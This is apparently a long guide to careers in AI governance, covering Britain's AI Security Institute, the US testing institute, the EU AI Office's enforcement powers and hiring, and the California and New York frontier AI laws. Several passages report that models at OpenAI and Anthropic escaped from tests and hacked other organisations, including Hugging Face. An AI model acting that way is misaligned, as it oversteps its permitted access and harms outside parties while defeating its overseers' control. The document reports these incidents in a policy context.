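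AISI's clearest effect so far has been on policy. Its advert for a director says it has "driven concrete safety improvements" at AI companies, but does not name any. At the end of November 2026, its directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they were "highly uncertain" about this. They also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

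Burnham read part of the letter to a parliamentary committee on November 30, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The same day, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and said Britain would seek an agreement on AI safety when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. AISI will publish proposed international standards for the G20 to discuss. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out these plans.

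Burnham had reasons to act besides the letter. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, and hackers had just attacked the pensions ministry, apparently with AI's help. He would probably have said something about AI anyway. But his central claim came from AISI, whose policy staff now have to write standards that other governments will read. Negotiations with companies have barely begun, and they will determine whether any company changes a model because of those standards.

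### Whether closeness to the White House helps

The best argument for moving CAISSI's leaders to the White House is that testers who cannot block a release need someone powerful to listen to them. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need for the move. Others told the Associated Press that it could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The GPT-5.6 case supports their view, since OpenAI waited for the tests at the request of White House offices.

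Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in these institutions. None of the published reports shows that anyone changed a test result, but outsiders would struggle to detect a change when an institute keeps its results secret. Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

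Officials may have a good reason for some of the secrecy. The order to stop publishing came amid concern that people could use models like Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and a detailed report might show an attacker which model to choose. That would justify leaving out details, but it is a weaker reason for publishing nothing.

So far, Kratsios and Cairncross's involvement has brought more control over the institute than support for it. Lutnick invited them to help manage it around April, according to Reuters. In the following months it lost two directors, and Cairncross was one of the officials who told it to stop publishing. Its budget was still $10 million in November, though half a year is too short to judge the effect on funding.

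It may not bring lasting influence either, because the White House is divided over AI. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Cairncross thinks the Treasury has become too involved, while Bessent and his allies think Cairncross has lacked urgency. Cairncross's head of policy was planning to leave. In October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of coordinating AI policy. Testers who tie themselves to one official could lose influence when that official is overruled.

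Britain's institute is at least as close to its head of government. Leung worked for AISI and the prime minister at the same time. In August Ollie Ilott, a senior civil servant who had been recruiting AISI's new director, became head of an AI Taskforce in the prime minister's new office, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). Burnham nonetheless asked AISI to publish its letter, including the warnings, which suggests that an institute can be close to the prime minister and still be open with the public. It helped that the warnings suited his plans. Because AISI is part of a government department, a minister who disliked its findings could probably delay them too.

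The worry about the American institute's independence is therefore justified, mainly because of the secrecy. CAISI would probably be more useful if it reported to the White House and published its main findings than if the White House ignored it.

### Who can get a job there

The two institutes have very different rules on whom they can hire.

| | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Technical jobs | US citizens only | Almost any nationality, with visa sponsorship |
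| Policy and other jobs | US citizens only | People who meet civil service nationality rules |
| Pay | No salaries on its careers page | Director: £100,000 to £162,500. Technical staff: a base salary plus a "technical talent allowance" |
| Place of work | Washington or San Francisco, in person | London or six other cities, partly from home |

Under British rules, policy jobs are open to British and Irish citizens, Commonwealth citizens who already have the right to work in Britain, and many EU citizens with settled status. An American lawyer therefore usually could not work on AISI's agreements with companies, though an American engineer could join AISI on a sponsored visa. Some posts also require security clearance.

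The technical talent allowance is ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like. AISI also contributes 28.97% of base salary to a pension, or £28,970 a year for a director at the bottom of the pay scale. That is generous for a public employer, though AI companies can pay their specialists far more.

Policy applicants submit a CV and have two to four interviews, sometimes with a presentation or a take-home task. Class approvals are unlikely to help them, because the Commission granted those for technical skills that AISI could not find elsewhere in government. Many British civil servants can write a good briefing for a minister, so a policy hire is probably easier to replace than a specialist in testing models, unless the policy hire also understands the tests.

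AISI may soon have more money. The latest British Budget put another £500 million into a group of projects that includes frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The government has not said how much AISI will get.

80,000 Hours suggests testing jobs at CAISI in the United States, but the careers page said that none of CAISI's six teams was hiring when NIST last updated it, on September 30, 2026. The team that studies how people use AI in real settings still takes researchers through a fellowship programme run with the National Academies, with application rounds in February and August. The Partnerships team, which does most of the policy work, lists no other way to join.

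## The European Union's AI Office

Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Office has had legal powers that the American and British institutes lack. It can make a developer hand over documents and open a model to testers, and a developer that breaks the rules risks a large fine or losing access to the European market. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and enforces the 2024 AI Act.

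*European Union, AI Office* lists the office among the employers 80,000 Hours considers promising. It may be the best option anywhere for an EU citizen who wants formal power over frontier AI companies. But the office is small and has barely begun to use its powers. By early December it had sent out many questions, but no one had reported it opening formal proceedings against a developer.

### What the office can demand

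The AI Act covers companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. If a model poses a "systemic risk", its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce the risk and report serious incidents. Such risks include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, explains how the office's powers escalate. The office starts by requesting documents and information from a company. If the answers are inadequate, or the office's scientific panel raises an alarm, it can evaluate the company's model or appoint outside experts to do so. If it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk or, in the most extreme case, to restrict, withdraw or recall the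 model.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets testers ask for source code, the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) and anything the developer's own employees can reach. Testers can also make the developer switch off logs of their activity. METR and Redwood Research had far less access when they investigated the Hugging Face breach on OpenAI's terms. Before August, the Commission also depended on developers' goodwill. OpenAI had offered it access to a new model, but the Commission was still pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

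The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion. The 3% limit also applies to companies that withhold information, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*, although Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for them.

In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it shows that waiting would risk serious damage and that the company appears to have broken the AI Act. This is a higher standard than the American government had to meet in June, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's models the night after a phone call.

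The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those fail. Companies have until August 2027 to bring most models released before August 2025 into compliance.

### One case, from first talks to decision

The best-documented case so far concerns the models that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and hacked other organisations. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were already talking to both companies on July 31, two days before the new powers took effect. At this stage much of the work probably falls to policy officers, who deal with companies and other governments and keep the responsible commissioner informed. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that both companies handed over documents voluntarily,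 but that the office judged the documents insufficient.

The next step is a formal request for information. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the office sent its first batch on August 24, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models. More than 30 companies received one, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). In October the office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on the hacks, including whether they had hit any organisations in the EU.

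A technology specialist would work out what to ask, and a legal officer would word the request so that the company could not easily avoid answering. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot escape. Paralegals track the deadlines, file the replies and first review the documents.

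On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the companies' replies.

The specialists now have to judge whether the companies' account of their safeguards is believable. The legal officers have a harder problem, because the AI Act exempts research and both companies' models escaped during tests. Some lawyers therefore think the hacks are outside the office's authority. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, and the legal officers have to turn that into an argument that a court would accept. If the argument fails, the office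 will have little control over what companies do with a model before its release, when outsiders are least likely to notice problems.

No case has yet reached the later stages, but the implementing regulation sets them out. Once the Commission opens proceedings, the case team gathers evidence. The technology specialists may test the model or supervise outside experts, at this stage or earlier. If the team thinks the company broke the law, the Commission sends the company preliminary findings. The company gets at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It can also see the evidence, so paralegals prepare the file and legal officers decide which business secrets to black out.

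The Commission can then close the case or impose a fine. It can also accept promises from the company and make them legally binding, in which case policy officers may do much of the negotiating. The Commission normally has five years from the offence to impose a fine, but each formal step restarts this period, up to ten years in total.

A case under the AI Act could easily take a long time to have an effect. Christoph compares the Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of that law taking effect, and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year.

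Case teams also do not decide how strictly to enforce the rules. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide whether to step up regulation, because of the possible economic and geopolitical harm. A legal officer could therefore build a strong case that the Commission chooses not to pursue.

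### The 2027 contract jobs

In July 2026 the European Commission invited applications for about 40 jobs enforcing the AI Act in Brussels during 2027. The Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) sets out the terms. All the jobs are for contract agents, who are EU employees on fixed-term contracts. Their grades are called function groups, and group IV is the highest.

| Job | Group | Main duties | Minimum background |
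|---|---|---|---|
| Technology specialist | IV | Design and run model evaluations, investigate breaches, monitor new risks | Three-year degree, and skills in a field such as AI safety, security or auditing |
| Legal officer | IV | Check compliance, investigate breaches, help write guidelines and codes | Law degree, and two years' experience with a master's or three with a bachelor's |
| Operations specialist | IV | Follow up companies' replies, write briefings, keep cases moving | Three-year degree, and experience of coordination or project management |
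| Paralegal | III | Research, draft, manage case files, sort evidence | Post-secondary diploma and two years' experience |

The call lists no policy officer jobs, although the office says on its website that it recruits policy officers too. The operations job is the closest match for a generalist.

Legal officers must have experience in EU digital law, competition law or product safety law, including practical work on compliance, audits or investigations, which rules out many people who study AI governance. Applicants can get this experience at a public authority or by advising companies. A research fellowship in EU law would help someone learn the AI Act, but it would probably not count towards this requirement. A young lawyer may therefore do better to spend a few years at a national regulator or a law firm before applying.

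Applicants must be EU citizens. They need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of another. The office hires in several steps:

1. The applicant registers in a permanently open database run by the EU's personnel selection office, and separately tells the AI Office of their interest. The deadline for that second part was September 8.
2. When a job comes up, the office searches for the best matches.
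3. It may invite them to take computer-based multiple-choice tests, which everyone must pass before being hired.
4. A panel interviews the strongest candidates, in English and possibly a second language.
5. The person chosen provides documents to back up their application and has a medical check.

Passing the tests does not guarantee a job. In a separate notice for legal officers, the European Commission's *MAKE A DIFFERENCE* (2026), the office said it would contact only the applicants it selected for interview.

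The first contract lasts one year, and group IV staff spend the first nine months on probation. The Commission can renew the contract for up to six years in total. Neither notice lists a salary. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that job adverts in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000. EU staff pay little tax, and some get extra allowances for moving abroad or having a family. The 2027 jobs depend on the EU's budget, and the Commission says it may postpone or cancel them.

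Permanent officials have much more job security. They usually enter through an open competition, which can take a long time, but they can then stay for their whole career and move between departments. They also have the best chance of getting management posts. When the office opened, its head and the head of its regulation unit both came from other Commission jobs on AI policy, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission’s AI Office* (2024).

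Temporary agents fill a vacant post for a set time or do highly specialised work. Seconded national experts work at the Commission for a few years while staying on the payroll of their own government or, sometimes, another public body. Secondment, which resembles an American Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignment, could suit someone who already works on AI at a national ministry and wants to return there, but it is little use to someone outside government.

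### Too few staff

In summer 2026, 71 people worked in the two units that the new recruits will join, one for regulation and compliance and the other for AI safety. Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, with over 40 in the safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the safety unit at 36.

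With all 40 recruits, the two units would have about 110 people. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has called for at least 200. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. Both figures are judgments, but even the lower one is well above the Commission's plan. A recent reform also gave the office more to do, including supervising AI systems built into very large online platforms.

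The office was slow to fill some of its most important jobs. It had no head of AI safety from its creation in June 2024 until the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse in December 2025 (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). The search for a lead scientific adviser took even longer. The Commission advertised the job in late 2024 and opened it to outsiders after finding nobody suitable within the EU institutions (MLex, *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*). The Commission chose Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who studies how to verify and control automated systems, around the time enforcement began.

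Pay is part of the problem, because technical staff at leading AI companies can earn more than $1 million a year. Hiring takes months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that some candidates had accepted other jobs while they waited. The citizenship rule excludes most of the world's AI specialists, and many European specialists have moved to places such as London or San Francisco. At least two of the office's staff left for Britain's AI Security Institute in 2025.

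Informal pressure to balance nationalities may slow hiring further. The legal officer notice especially encourages applicants from 14 underrepresented countries, including Germany, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, but reserves no jobs for them.

The office has still attracted some strong specialists. The safety unit's first staff member, Jan Brauner, came from Oxford and RAND, and others joined from Google and the British institute. The Commission has answered critics mainly by pointing to its technical staff and recruiting more. It can also bring in outside experts for evaluations. The new jobs will add staff, but they have the same nationality rule and a contract of only one year, which is a lot to ask of someone leaving a secure job in industry.

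These problems increase the counterfactual impact an eligible applicant is likely to have. An EU citizen who can test frontier models and is willing to live in Brussels on a public salary would be hard to replace. Legal officers, like policy staff at the British institute, are probably easier to replace unless they also understand how AI models work.

### The code of practice

So far, people working with the office have probably had the most influence through its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks but gives little detail on how, so the code adds specifics such as the deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

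Independent experts led the drafting. Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers, chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on how companies govern themselves. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was one of Schaake's vice-chairs. The experts wrote several drafts, with comments from hundreds of companies, academics and campaign groups. The office's staff organised the process, and the Commission had to approve the result.

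The chairs therefore had a lot of informal power without joining the civil service. It is hard to say how much any one chair influenced the text, because companies, governments and officials all pushed for their own wording. Few people could follow this route, since most of the chairs were already prominent in their fields. Someone earlier in their career would have had a better chance of helping a chair with research or running the process from inside the office.

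By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta has not signed. The Commission says it will place more trust in companies that sign and send more questions to those that don't. Uuk said frontier developers were interested in using the code as a baseline for AI worldwide.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but their models still broke into other companies' systems during tests in 2026. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the incidents have made legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend. The code may have led companies to do useful work on other risks, but there is little evidence of this. The requests the office has been sending since August should give it a better idea of what signatories actually do.

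### Other ways to work on the AI Act

Each EU country must have at least one authority that checks AI systems on its market and another that oversees the bodies certifying high-risk systems. Governments had to name these authorities by August 2025, but the Commission's list of national contact points covered only 8 of the 27 countries in March 2026 (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Only the Commission supervises general-purpose models, so most of the national authorities' work is further from long-term risk. Working at one can still give a lawyer the investigative experience that the AI Office wants, and staff may later go to Brussels as seconded experts.

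Researchers can apply to join the scientific panel when the Commission seeks new members. Its 60 independent experts can warn the office about a systemic risk, which may trigger an evaluation. The Commission can also appoint them directly to carry out an evaluation. Before appointing an expert, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the past 12 months, so anyone who wants to do this work should be careful about consulting for them. Campaign groups and academics can also seek seats on the advisory forum, alongside industry.

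Standards bodies offer a slower route. Two European organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards for high-risk AI systems, and companies that follow the finished standards will generally be presumed to comply with the law. Experts usually join through their country's standards body. A few European groups representing consumers, workers and the environment also have a right to take part, but not to vote. Companies can afford to send staff to meetings for years, so a campaigner who understands the technical details may be one of very few participants not working for industry. These standards mostly concern uses such as hiring and medical devices, so people who worry most about loss of control would probably do more at the AI Office.

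## The California and New York laws on frontier AI

European officials can now order a company to take a dangerous AI model off the market. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden companies to release such a model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that mainly requires companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York similarly softened its RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

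### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democrat who represented San Francisco in the state Senate, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. He had worked as a lawyer in the city attorney's office and then sat on the city's Board of Supervisors. He was best known for his housing bills.

In California an outside group can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means helping to write it, finding witnesses and lobbying for votes. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action, and Encode, a youth-led group that Sneha Revanur founded as a teenager. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer, worked on the bill at the Action Fund. He later moved to Encode, where he worked on SB 53 and is now general counsel. Wiener's aides did much of the daily negotiating, but press accounts rarely named them, so their contribution is as hard to judge as that of congressional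 staff.

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage. The bill would also have required them to be able to shut a model down completely.

Company policy staff changed the bill before it reached the governor. In July 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a proposed state agency and to bar the attorney general from suing over poor safety practices before any harm occurred. Wiener accepted much of this in August, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI still opposed it. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the federal government should set the rules on such risks. Meta, Google and several large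 investors also opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress.

Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models for their size and cost, whether or not they were used in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security because smaller models might be just as dangerous. The second objection is fair, and it applies to any threshold based on computing power. But a bill that misses some dangerous models can still be better than no bill, and Newsom later signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

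### The expert group and SB 53

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked three academics to help him find a better approach: Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Jennifer Tour Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state supreme court who runs the Carnegie Endowment. Their group's final report, published in June 2025, recommended more openness from developers, a system for reporting incidents, protection for whistleblowers and assessment by outside experts. Scott Singer of Carnegie, one of the report's main writers, later led *Trust but Verify*, the study of how California should carry out the law.

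Wiener had introduced SB 53 on January 7, 2025, according to AGORA. At first it dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July he added transparency rules that drew heavily on the group's report, which made the bill much harder for Newsom to reject. Encode and Economic Security California Action were sponsors again, joined by a newer group, the Secure AI Project. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, and Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after the veto.

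The two California bills differ most in what they would do about a model that its developer knows to be dangerous.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if it creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Not forbidden, but large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None required |
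| Reporting an incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if the danger is imminent |
| Highest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

Newsom and the companies that had fought SB 1047 wanted to drop the ban on release, and the expert group supplied an alternative that Wiener could accept. According to the California Assembly's analysis, the resulting bill "does not prescribe any particular standards", and a developer only has to explain whether and how it manages the risks.

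The audits have a different history, because the experts favoured outside assessment. Wiener's July draft of SB 53 would have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement in September. The removal suited the industry groups opposing the bill, but the final bargaining was mostly private, so it is hard to say whose objection was decisive.

The penalties are not quite comparable. SB 1047's percentages would have applied to violations that caused serious harm or an imminent threat to public safety, and would have meant at least $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered. SB 53's fines are mainly for failing to publish or report required information, or for lying about it. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the level at which SB 53's stricter duties begin, would pay at most 0.2% of that revenue for one violation.

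### New York follows

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, came to politics from a more technical background than Wiener. He had been a computer engineer at Palantir, a data company, and says he left over its work on immigration enforcement. Andrew Gounardes sponsored the bill in the state Senate. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It barred large developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations.

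Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a weaker version of the bill. In her signing memorandum, she complained that the bill would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law firm Davis Polk notes that she approved it on December 19, 2025, on the condition that amendments bring it closer to California's law. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, removed the ban on deployment and reduced the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, thanked Hochul and welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy".

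New York did keep the shorter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and it created a specialist office. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that Bores's original text would have let the attorney general see developers' unredacted safety plans, but the final law sends reports to the new office, which is within the Department of Financial Services. A client note from the law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), adds that this office can make rules. Its staff may therefore be able to fix some gaps in the law without waiting for legislators.

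In both states the governor had more influence over the final text than anyone else, because legislatures rarely override vetoes. This supports 80,000 Hours' advice to look at governors' offices as well as legislatures. But the governors had strong bills to soften only because Wiener and Bores introduced them. Wiener looks particularly hard to replace, since he tried again the year after a public defeat.

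### The jobs

SB 53 gave new work to existing California agencies. The Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) receives reports of incidents. It says large developers must also send it summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Somebody there has to read these summaries and notice when one is evasive, which requires technical knowledge an emergency agency doesn't usually have. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), only the attorney general can take a company to court, so a lawyer who wants to enforce SB 53 would have to work for the attorney general.

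The California Department of Technology advises legislators on whether the law's definitions still cover the right models and companies. The California Council on Science and Technology, a nonprofit, advertised a fellowship at the department for a mid-career AI expert, running from May 2026 to June 2027. The effective altruism movement's *Opportunities Board* lists the salary as $90,000 to $110,000, with possible exceptions for outstanding candidates. The fellow gathers the views of interested groups, contributes to reports for the legislature, and advises on frontier AI safety and transparency. They can work from anywhere in California, with some travel to Sacramento. The pay is lower than the $130,000 that Horizon offers its mid-level fellows, but the work is much more directly related to a law already in force.

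New York is staffing a new AI oversight office from scratch. Hochul proposed the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) in January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Gov. Hochul Unveils New AI Watchdog Agency as NY Tech Laws Mount*, 2026), but did not announce its first full-time hire until September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). When she announced the hire, she also said the state might require safeguards such as a "kill switch", much like the shutdown duty in SB 1047.

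DIGIT's assistant director for policy reviews companies' reports, recommends policy, manages AI experts and deals with other governments, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Assistant Director for Policy, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety & Education (RAISE)* (2026). The job pays $127,507 to $160,911, plus $4,000 for people based around New York City. Applicants needed a bachelor's degree and ten years' relevant experience, including three in jobs involving AI. A law degree could substitute for six years of experience and a doctorate for seven, so a lawyer in their early thirties might have qualified.

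The policy job is a temporary appointment "at the pleasure of the appointing authority", so the state can dismiss its holder far more easily than an ordinary civil servant. The New York State Department of Financial Services advertised a permanent operations job at the same salary, but its holder has no more protection from dismissal. Applications for both closed on September 17. The office does not sponsor visas.

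Another option for lawyers is the unit that New York Attorney General Letitia James announced on November 17 to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws. James chose Cristy Phillips, a former special counsel in her economic justice division, to lead it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The unit was hiring in November. It will also help other investigators in the attorney general's office and develop policy proposals, so its lawyers should have useful work even if few companies break the RAISE Act.

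(Attorneys general also supervise charities, which gave two of them a say over OpenAI's structure.)

The campaign groups behind these bills also need staff who can negotiate legal text and estimate how legislators will vote. A small group can give a young lawyer responsibilities that a law firm would reserve for a partner. The work can be uncomfortable. In October 2025 Calvin said that OpenAI had sent a sheriff's deputy to his home with a subpoena for, among other things, his private messages with legislators about SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to know who was funding its critics during its lawsuit with Elon Musk.

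Researchers may find work at a new state centre at Binghamton University, which will study whether AI systems are secure and whether people can manipulate them. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports $55 million in funding for the centre.

### What companies have reported

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, but the public does not know how many incidents companies have reported. The emergency office's yearly summaries of combined, anonymised reports begin in 2027, according to McGuireWoods. OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face was arguably not reportable, but the attorney general's investigation of the hack is the most important enforcement step so far. It could show whether SB 53 gives the state any power over a company whose model does something alarming without killing or injuring anyone.

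New York cannot enforce the RAISE Act until January. DIGIT opened its portal on November 10 so that large developers could register before then. EconoTimes reports that these developers must also pay fees to fund the state's oversight. This should make DIGIT's budget more secure than that of the federal testing institute. All frontier developers, including smaller ones, must report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it happened.

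New Yorkers will not be able to read those reports. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the state's public-records law does not apply to them. This secrecy may make companies more candid, and it could keep useful details from attackers. But it will make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the office receiving the reports investigates them or files them away.

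Officials in other states might at least be able to see New York's frontier AI safety reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sharing them through a secure platform that financial regulators already have. An official at DIGIT could take up this idea without having to persuade legislators, and it would be especially useful to states with no AI specialists.

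### Two authors run for Congress

Wiener and Bores both ran for Congress in 2026. Wiener sought the seat that Pelosi is giving up in January. Pelosi endorsed his opponent, San Francisco supervisor Connie Chan, but Wiener won in November, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026).

Bores had a harder time because Leading the Future, a political group whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen, made him its main target. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) reported that groups partly funded by Anthropic then supported him. By the end, Leading the Future's affiliate had spent about $8 million against him, while groups linked to Anthropic and one funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen had together spent about $18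 million in his favour, according to City & State (2026), citing Politico.

He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, a fellow Assembly member. Lasher led 39% to 35% with most votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026).

Bores lost even though the side supporting him spent more than twice as much as the industry side, which makes it hard to argue that the industry bought his defeat. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Leading the Future had therefore spent about $8 million to stop the law's author, and one of the law's co-sponsors won instead. Calvin told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash nearly carried him to victory. Calvin's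 employer had campaigned for the RAISE Act, so he has a reason to favour this explanation, but the spending clearly made Bores much better known.

The money may have had more effect on people who were not on the ballot. Bores warned that it would deter other legislators from regulating AI, and someone in a marginal seat might well abandon a bill on chatbots to avoid a multimillion-dollar campaign against them. It is mildly reassuring that in June Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, won his race for the state Senate after attacking AI money in politics and resisting White House pressure to drop a transparency bill.

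If Bores had won, he would have owed part of his victory to groups funded by Anthropic, a company he wanted to regulate. He had written the RAISE Act before the groups spent anything, so they were probably backing views he already held. Still, voters could reasonably have wondered how he would treat Anthropic if it later opposed one of his bills. This concern does not apply to Lasher, who told Anthropic and OpenAI "to get lost", according to the headline of Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*.

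Working for a candidate is a more realistic plan for most people than winning an election. 80,000 Hours recommends campaign work as a way into congressional jobs if the candidate wins. Wiener must now staff an office in Washington, and people who already know him and his AI bills should have an advantage. Bores's campaign staff may have worked just as hard and learned as much, but he has no congressional office to hire them for.

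### Whether states offer more influence per person

The first argument for focusing on states is speed. SB 53 took less than nine months from introduction to signature, while Congress has yet to pass anything similar. 80,000 Hours explains that one party dominates many state legislatures, so fewer people can block a bill. The nine-month figure slightly understates the time California needed, because Wiener had already spent most of 2024 on SB 1047, and many of the arguments were over before SB 53 was introduced.

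The argument about thin staffing is stronger. New York's office made its first full-time hire in September, and it will decide how the state reviews safety reports from some of the world's most valuable companies. One person who understands frontier models could shape the office's forms, rules and later hiring. They would probably have less freedom in a large federal department, where other specialists and several layers of managers would check their work.

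State rules can also reach far beyond the state, because large companies often follow one big state's rules everywhere to avoid the expense of running two systems. This is called the California Effect. It works especially well for published safety plans, since a document posted for Californians is available to everyone. Other states may also copy California's law. New York rewrote the RAISE Act to match SB 53, and Illinois's law, SB 315, starts in 2027. But a New York official adds less as the state's law gets closer to California's, except where New York goes further, as with its 72-hour deadline and its power to make rules.

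Federal preemption could undo much of this work. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed ten-year ban on certain state AI laws. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). The order also threatened states' federal funding. It cannot set aside a state law by itself, so the administration has to persuade a court or Congress to do so.

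The Justice Department set up a task force to bring such cases, but in the months after the order the consultancy ML Strategies found no public sign that the task force had acted against any state. The administration also tried political pressure, as it did with Fiefia in Utah. The threat has not stopped either state. Hochul signed the final RAISE Act more than three months after the order, and California announced further rules in the autumn of 2026.

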